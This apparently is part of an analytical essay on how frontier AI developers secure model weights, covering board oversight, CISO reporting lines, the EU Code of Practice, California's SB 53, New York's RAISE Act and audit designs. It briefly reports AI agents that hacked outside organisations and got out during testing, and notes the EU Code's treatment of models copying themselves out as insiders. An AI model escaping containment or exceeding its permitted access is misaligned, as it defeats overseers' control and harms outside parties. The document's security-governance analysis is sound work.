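In the 2025 edition of the UK government's annual *Cyber Security Breaches Survey*, 72% of businesses said that cyber security was a high priority for their senior management, but only 27% had a board member responsible for it, down from 38% in 2021. A business can call security a priority without committing any of a director's time to it. However, most British businesses are very small, and larger ones are much more likely to have a board member responsible for security.

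A director responsible for security needs to talk regularly with the security staff. One who only hears a prepared presentation four times a year will mostly learn what managers decided to present. *Boards Are Having the Wrong Conversations About Cybersecurity* (2023), by Lucia Milică and Keri Pearlson, describes a survey of 600 board members. Only 47% sat on boards that regularly interacted with their CISO, and almost a third met the CISO only at board presentations. Milică worked for Proofpoint, which sells security products, but the finding is consistent with the concern about OpenAI's part-time committee.

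Neither survey singles out AI companies. The closest equivalent for them is *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, for which Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked specialists in 2023 about 50 possible practices for leading AI developers. They invited 92 people from the companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. About 98% agreed that developers should assess risks before release and commission outside audits of their models. Respondents broadly supported most of the list, which included a chief risk officer and an internal audit function.

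The 2023 survey is now mainly of historical interest, because most of the companies had not yet published a framework, but it is still revealing next to the SaferAI scores. Specialists, including some who worked for the developers, broadly supported these practices in 2023, yet two years later most of the frameworks still left out both the risk officer and the auditor. Survey respondents could support a practice without having to fund it or lose an argument over a launch date.

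### Should security answer to the people who set release dates?

A manager who sets release dates may have good personal reasons to accept a risk that is bad for the company. Suppose a one-month delay would cost the company $20 million and lower the chance of a $10 billion theft from 3% to 2%. The delay saves $100 million in expected losses, so the company should accept it. But the manager will lose a $200,000 bonus if the launch is late. If a theft would cost the manager $2 million in future pay, the delay is worth only $20,000 to them, and they will want to launch on time. (These figures are invented.)

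A CISO with the final say might delay a launch too long. Suppose a second month of delay would cost another $20 million and lower the chance of theft only from 2% to 1.9%, reducing the expected loss by $10 million. The company should launch, but the CISO may insist on waiting because people will blame the CISO for a theft and not for lost sales.

Someone who answers for both the sales and the losses should therefore settle the disagreement. In most companies that is the chief executive. But chief executives of AI companies face strong pressure to launch. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which summarises an Axios report, says some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic fear that executives could put commercial interests before safety. California's attorney general has made a similar allegation in a lawsuit over OpenAI's safety incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety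 agreement with four firms*.

Keeping security staff close to product teams also has good reasons behind it. A security engineer who attends the first design meeting can prevent a problem that a distant reviewer would find a week before launch. Product teams are more likely to listen to someone who understands their work. At a start-up with 15 people, the same founder may have to set the release date and approve the safeguards, and hiring a separate executive would waste money.

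There is little direct evidence about which reporting line works better. A 2014 article in the magazine *CSO*, based on a PwC survey, reported that companies whose CISO answered to the head of IT had 14% more downtime from security incidents than companies whose CISO answered to the chief executive. The reporting line may not have caused the difference, since companies that take security seriously are more likely to give their CISO a senior position. Downtime is also a poor measure of theft.

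For a frontier developer, the most sensible compromise is to have security engineers work inside the product teams while the CISO decides their pay and promotion. The CISO should report to the chief executive and have the right to go to the board. The product team can still argue that a safeguard isn't worth the delay, and will sometimes be right. If the chief executive agrees with the product team, the CISO should send a written objection to the board member for security before the launch, while the board can still stop it.

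## Outside checks: laws, other industries' rules and scorecards

A CISO who objects to a launch has a stronger case if the launch would break the law. The European Union, California and New York have adopted laws that deal with the security of frontier models, but only the EU's rules go into much detail about how to protect those models.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe to protect those models, and the sites that hold them, against cyber attack. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply, but companies that don't sign it must still obey the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic,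 Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign at all.

That chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, requires each company to write a Security Goal stating which attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover insiders and outside groups of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. These attackers almost exactly match RAND's OC3, so the Code's minimum is close to SL3.

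The company must add any other attackers it expects. The Code doesn't list foreign states among these, so the company has some room to leave them out. But a company that has warned its shareholders about theft by states, as Anthropic has, would find it hard to tell a regulator that it doesn't expect state attackers.

The Code's definition of insiders includes senior managers, senior researchers, spies who have taken a job at the company, and AI models that copy themselves out of its systems. Anthropic's security target excludes "sophisticated insiders", which would be difficult to reconcile with this definition.

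The Code also lists specific safeguards, including:

- a register of every device and place that holds the weights
- encryption, with confidential computing where appropriate
- limits on outgoing data, and a review at least every six months of who has access
- background checks on staff and contractors who might reach unreleased weights
- inspections of data centres for unauthorised people and devices
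- frequent attempts to break in, and periodic tests of employees' integrity.

A company can replace a listed safeguard with another that achieves the same objective, but must explain why. The rules do not apply to a model if a more capable one is already free to download, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one.

The list has two important gaps. It contains almost nothing about algorithmic insights, and it calls for outside security reviews only if the company judges its own expertise to be inadequate.

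Before putting a model on the market, the company sends a report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The report describes the company's Security Goal and how its safeguards meet it. The AI Office sees the whole report unless national security law forbids it, while the public gets a summary at most. If somebody steals the weights, the company must tell the AI Office within five days of finding out and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

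### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, relies mainly on publicity. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or copying by insiders or outsiders. SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection, so a company could comply by publishing a weak plan and carrying it out. The company can remove details that would endanger security or reveal trade secrets, but it must describe what it removed and why.

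New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, higher fines for repeat violations and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee it. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
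|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Providers of the most advanced models | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue | Largely as in California |
| Attackers named | Insiders, well-equipped criminals, others the company expects | Insiders and outsiders, at no stated level | Largely as in California |
| Assets named | Models and the sites that hold them | Unreleased weights | Unreleased weights |
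| What the public sees | A summary, where necessary | The framework, and a report on each new model | Largely as in California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Five days for a serious security breach | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
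| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

A company can write one framework for both Europe and California. An outline by METR (2025) marks which items come from the EU Code and which from SB 53.

The reporting rules differ in what companies must report, as well as in their deadlines. Suppose a thief copies an unreleased model's weights and nobody is hurt. A company that signed the EU Code has to tell the AI Office within five days. In California it doesn't have to report the theft, because SB 53 counts the theft of weights as a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. New York largely borrowed California's definitions. By the time someone is hurt, the authorities may have lost months they could have used to look for the thief or warn likely victims. Investors in a US-listed company might learn of the theft before California's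 officials do.

A real incident also shows how narrow California's definition is. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026, unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. SB 53 probably did not require a report, since the users reached the model rather than its weights and there is no sign that anyone was hurt.

The fines differ even more. For a company with annual sales of $60 billion, the EU's maximum is $1.8 billion, while California's $1 million is about nine minutes of sales. If obeying the rules meant a delay costing $100 million, the delay would be worthwhile if the chance of the full EU fine were above about 6%. California's fine could not justify the delay even if it were certain. In California, bad publicity and lawsuits may matter more to a company than the fine.

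Congress has not passed an equivalent federal law. In July 2026, Soares reported that US lawmakers wanted developers to be able to suspend or shut down a dangerous model. But a developer couldn't shut down a stolen copy running on the thief's machines.

### Europe's first requests for information

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to demand information, test models, order new safeguards, issue fines and have a model withdrawn from the market. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the AI Office prefers to start with informal technical discussions. Businesses that build products on a model can also complain to the AI Office about its developer, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says a well-supported complaint can lead to an inquiry.

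The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some concerned model theft. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said she wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, and whether they protect their physical infrastructure well. She later named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). The public can't judge either company's security from the requests without seeing the answers.

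By October the EU was investigating both companies because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The answer could also affect protection against human thieves, because the agents got out during testing and a company's most valuable model is often one it has not released. If the Act did not cover unreleased models, the protection of their weights in Europe would depend on whether the company had voluntarily signed the Code.

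The AI Office also has few staff for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 when the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit. A report by the organisation Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

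The drafters assumed that the strictest rules would apply to between five and 15 companies, so there would be two to seven of the 36 staff for each company. That is probably enough to read the companies' reports and ask good questions, but it is not enough to test the defences of data centres in several countries, especially as the same staff also have to evaluate the models.

### Promises to the White House

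Before these laws, the US government mostly relied on promises. In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. One commitment was to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, three of which covered weight security: secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and access only for staff whose jobs required it. Two researchers independently scored every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest by discussing them with colleagues.

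Weight security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, at either 17% or 22.9%, compared with an average of 53% for companies' overall scores. The two averages arise because the paper gives conflicting scores for Palantir, a data-analysis company. The text counts it among 11 companies that scored zero, which produces the 17% average in the paper's summary. The detailed table gives it full marks, which leaves ten companies at zero and produces the 22.9% average. The 17% figure is more likely to be right, because the text also describes Anthropic as the only company that disclosed an insider programme.

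A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, not that the weights were unprotected. The companies had never promised to publish their security measures. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that fully disclosing how a company guards its weights could weaken the protection. They still think most companies could say more, since at least one company had provided evidence for each of the three indicators. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so the commitment barely applied to them.

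The study is therefore better evidence about the commitments than about the companies' defences. Nobody had specified what counted as keeping them or who would check. The SaferAI scores have a similar limit because they depend on what companies choose to write down. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fit each company's role and require a public progress report, perhaps six months after signing.

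### Rules from nuclear, chemical and health-care security

Other industries have had longer to learn how to make companies pay for security. For *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes, including ones for nuclear, chemical and health-care organisations. They also interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cyber security. They found that an effective regime needs four things:

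1. An organisation with the authority, money and expertise to run it.
2. Clear security requirements.
3. A way to check whether companies meet them.
4. Penalties, or benefits that a company can lose.

Regimes with a weakness in any of these had more gaps in security. America's rules for chemical plants show how quickly a regime can fail. In July 2023 Congress let the law behind them expire, and federal inspectors lost the power to enforce the standards, even though the standards were as sensible as before.

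By this test, SB 53 is weak on the second and third elements because it sets no minimum level of security and does not provide for inspections. The EU's rules include all four elements, but its supervisors are short of staff.

Mitch and colleagues propose four ways to govern AI security and rate each on the protection it would achieve, the chance that companies would comply and the burden on industry.

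| Approach | Protection | Compliance | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government sets standards for all developers of high-risk models and enforces them | High | High | High |
| Developers must meet standards if they want to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| An industry body certifies companies that volunteer | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Companies regulate themselves, with government help on standards, intelligence, testing and staff vetting | Low | Low | Low |

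The ratings are the researchers' judgements, because nobody has tried the first three approaches on frontier developers. Mitch and colleagues don't recommend one approach, and think the choice should depend on how dangerous AI is and how much the market already rewards good security. If a theft could cause people outside the company tens of billions of dollars of harm, as in the earlier externality example, only the first approach is likely to make every developer pay for enough protection. The second wouldn't affect developers willing to give up government contracts.

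Some practices from these industries would transfer well to AI. The US nuclear regulator tells power plants what kind of attacker they must be able to defeat, then stages mock attacks to see whether they can. Frontier developers could face the same kind of test. The EU's Security Goal also describes the attackers a company should be able to stop, but each company writes its own. The chemical rules sorted plants into tiers by risk. Doing the same for AI would spare a small start-up from rules designed for a company with a dangerous unreleased model.

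Nuclear security is a poor guide in other respects. Inspectors can count nuclear fuel to see if any is missing, but a thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place. A reactor may run for decades with few changes, while an AI company may replace its best model within months, so an inspection of the company soon goes out of date. Nuclear plant operators also don't face the pressure AI companies do to build the next model before a rival.

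The biggest difference is who defends against foreign states. American rules do not require nuclear operators to protect their plants against attack by an enemy state, because that is the government's job. The strictest of RAND's four approaches would have AI companies defend themselves against states. That is a reasonable demand on a private company only if the government shares its intelligence and helps with testing and staff vetting.

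### Checking security without exposing it

An outsider can verify a company's security without publishing the details if a trusted examiner sees the evidence and everyone else sees only a short conclusion. A confidential audit of a frontier developer might work like this:

1. The company makes claims that someone can test, such as "no more than 15 people can copy the weights" or "we will detect a large transfer within a day".
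2. The auditors, who have passed background checks, work on the company's premises and machines and take no files away.
3. They compare the claims with access records and interview staff without managers present.
4. They put a meaningless file the size of the model in the secure store and try to get it out, recording when somebody notices.
5. The company receives the full findings, and the regulator reads them on site.
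6. The public learns who did the audit and when, which sites it covered, which class of attacker it considered and whether any serious problem remains.

The public statement would let an investor or customer compare companies while giving a thief very little information. For example, a developer might state that it met its target against OC3 at four of its five sites. An investor could then ask about the fifth site, but so could a spy. The statement should therefore give the number of sites without naming them, and the company should fix the weakest one before publication if it can.

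Outside audits depend on the auditor's independence. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, because it wants to be hired again. A regulator could instead assign auditors from an approved list and bill the company. Auditors also become targets for attackers, because an auditor who has examined several developers knows the weaknesses of each.

Government testers have some advantages over private ones. They may know attack methods that intelligence agencies keep secret, and they can hold classified results. RAND's strictest approach includes penetration tests by the government. But a company may hesitate to show its defences to a government that might one day want access to its models. A company with customers in several countries may also have to satisfy several governments.

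A regulator also has to protect what it collects. The AI Office receives descriptions of many leading developers' safeguards, which would help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to attack and how. The regulator could reduce this risk by going to the company's premises to read the most sensitive material, though this would take more time.

A company that isn't ready for an audit can still publish milestones. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that companies commit to specific improvements on the way to SL4, set dates for them and report progress. It cites Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap as a partial example. Outsiders can see whether a company reported meeting a date, but not whether the new safeguard works.

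### When compliance replaces judgement

A company that has passed an audit may still have weak security. In September 2013, the American retailer Target was certified as meeting the payment-card industry's security standard. Within about three months, criminals had stolen the details of some 40 million customer cards.

Written standards can make this worse by shifting managers' attention. Suppose a security team has $10 million left in its budget. It believes the greatest danger is a supplier's tool with access to research discussions, but an auditor will check whether the company has replaced its door readers. The team will probably buy the door readers, because the audit doesn't cover the tool. A CISO who has passed every check will also find it harder to persuade the board to spend more.

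Rules also go out of date. A standard written in 2024 would not have accounted for how cheaply Hacktron could use AI agents to get into OpenAI's code.

These are good reasons for governments to write the rules carefully, but weak reasons to have none. Companies left to their own judgement have made basic mistakes, as OpenAI did with its forum logins. Fixed rules work well for precautions that almost every developer needs, such as multifactor login and a list of every copy of the weights. An auditor can check these quickly, and a company has little to gain from arguing about them.

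For more capable attackers, a regulator should specify what the defences must stop and let the company decide how. The EU Code partly does this by accepting alternatives to its listed safeguards. But judging an unusual design takes much more expertise than checking a familiar one, and a company can exploit that by describing a cheap substitute as an innovation. Realistic break-in tests are the best protection against this, because the testers don't have to follow a checklist. If they get in through a weakness the standard doesn't cover, the regulator should change the standard as well as make the company fix the weakness.
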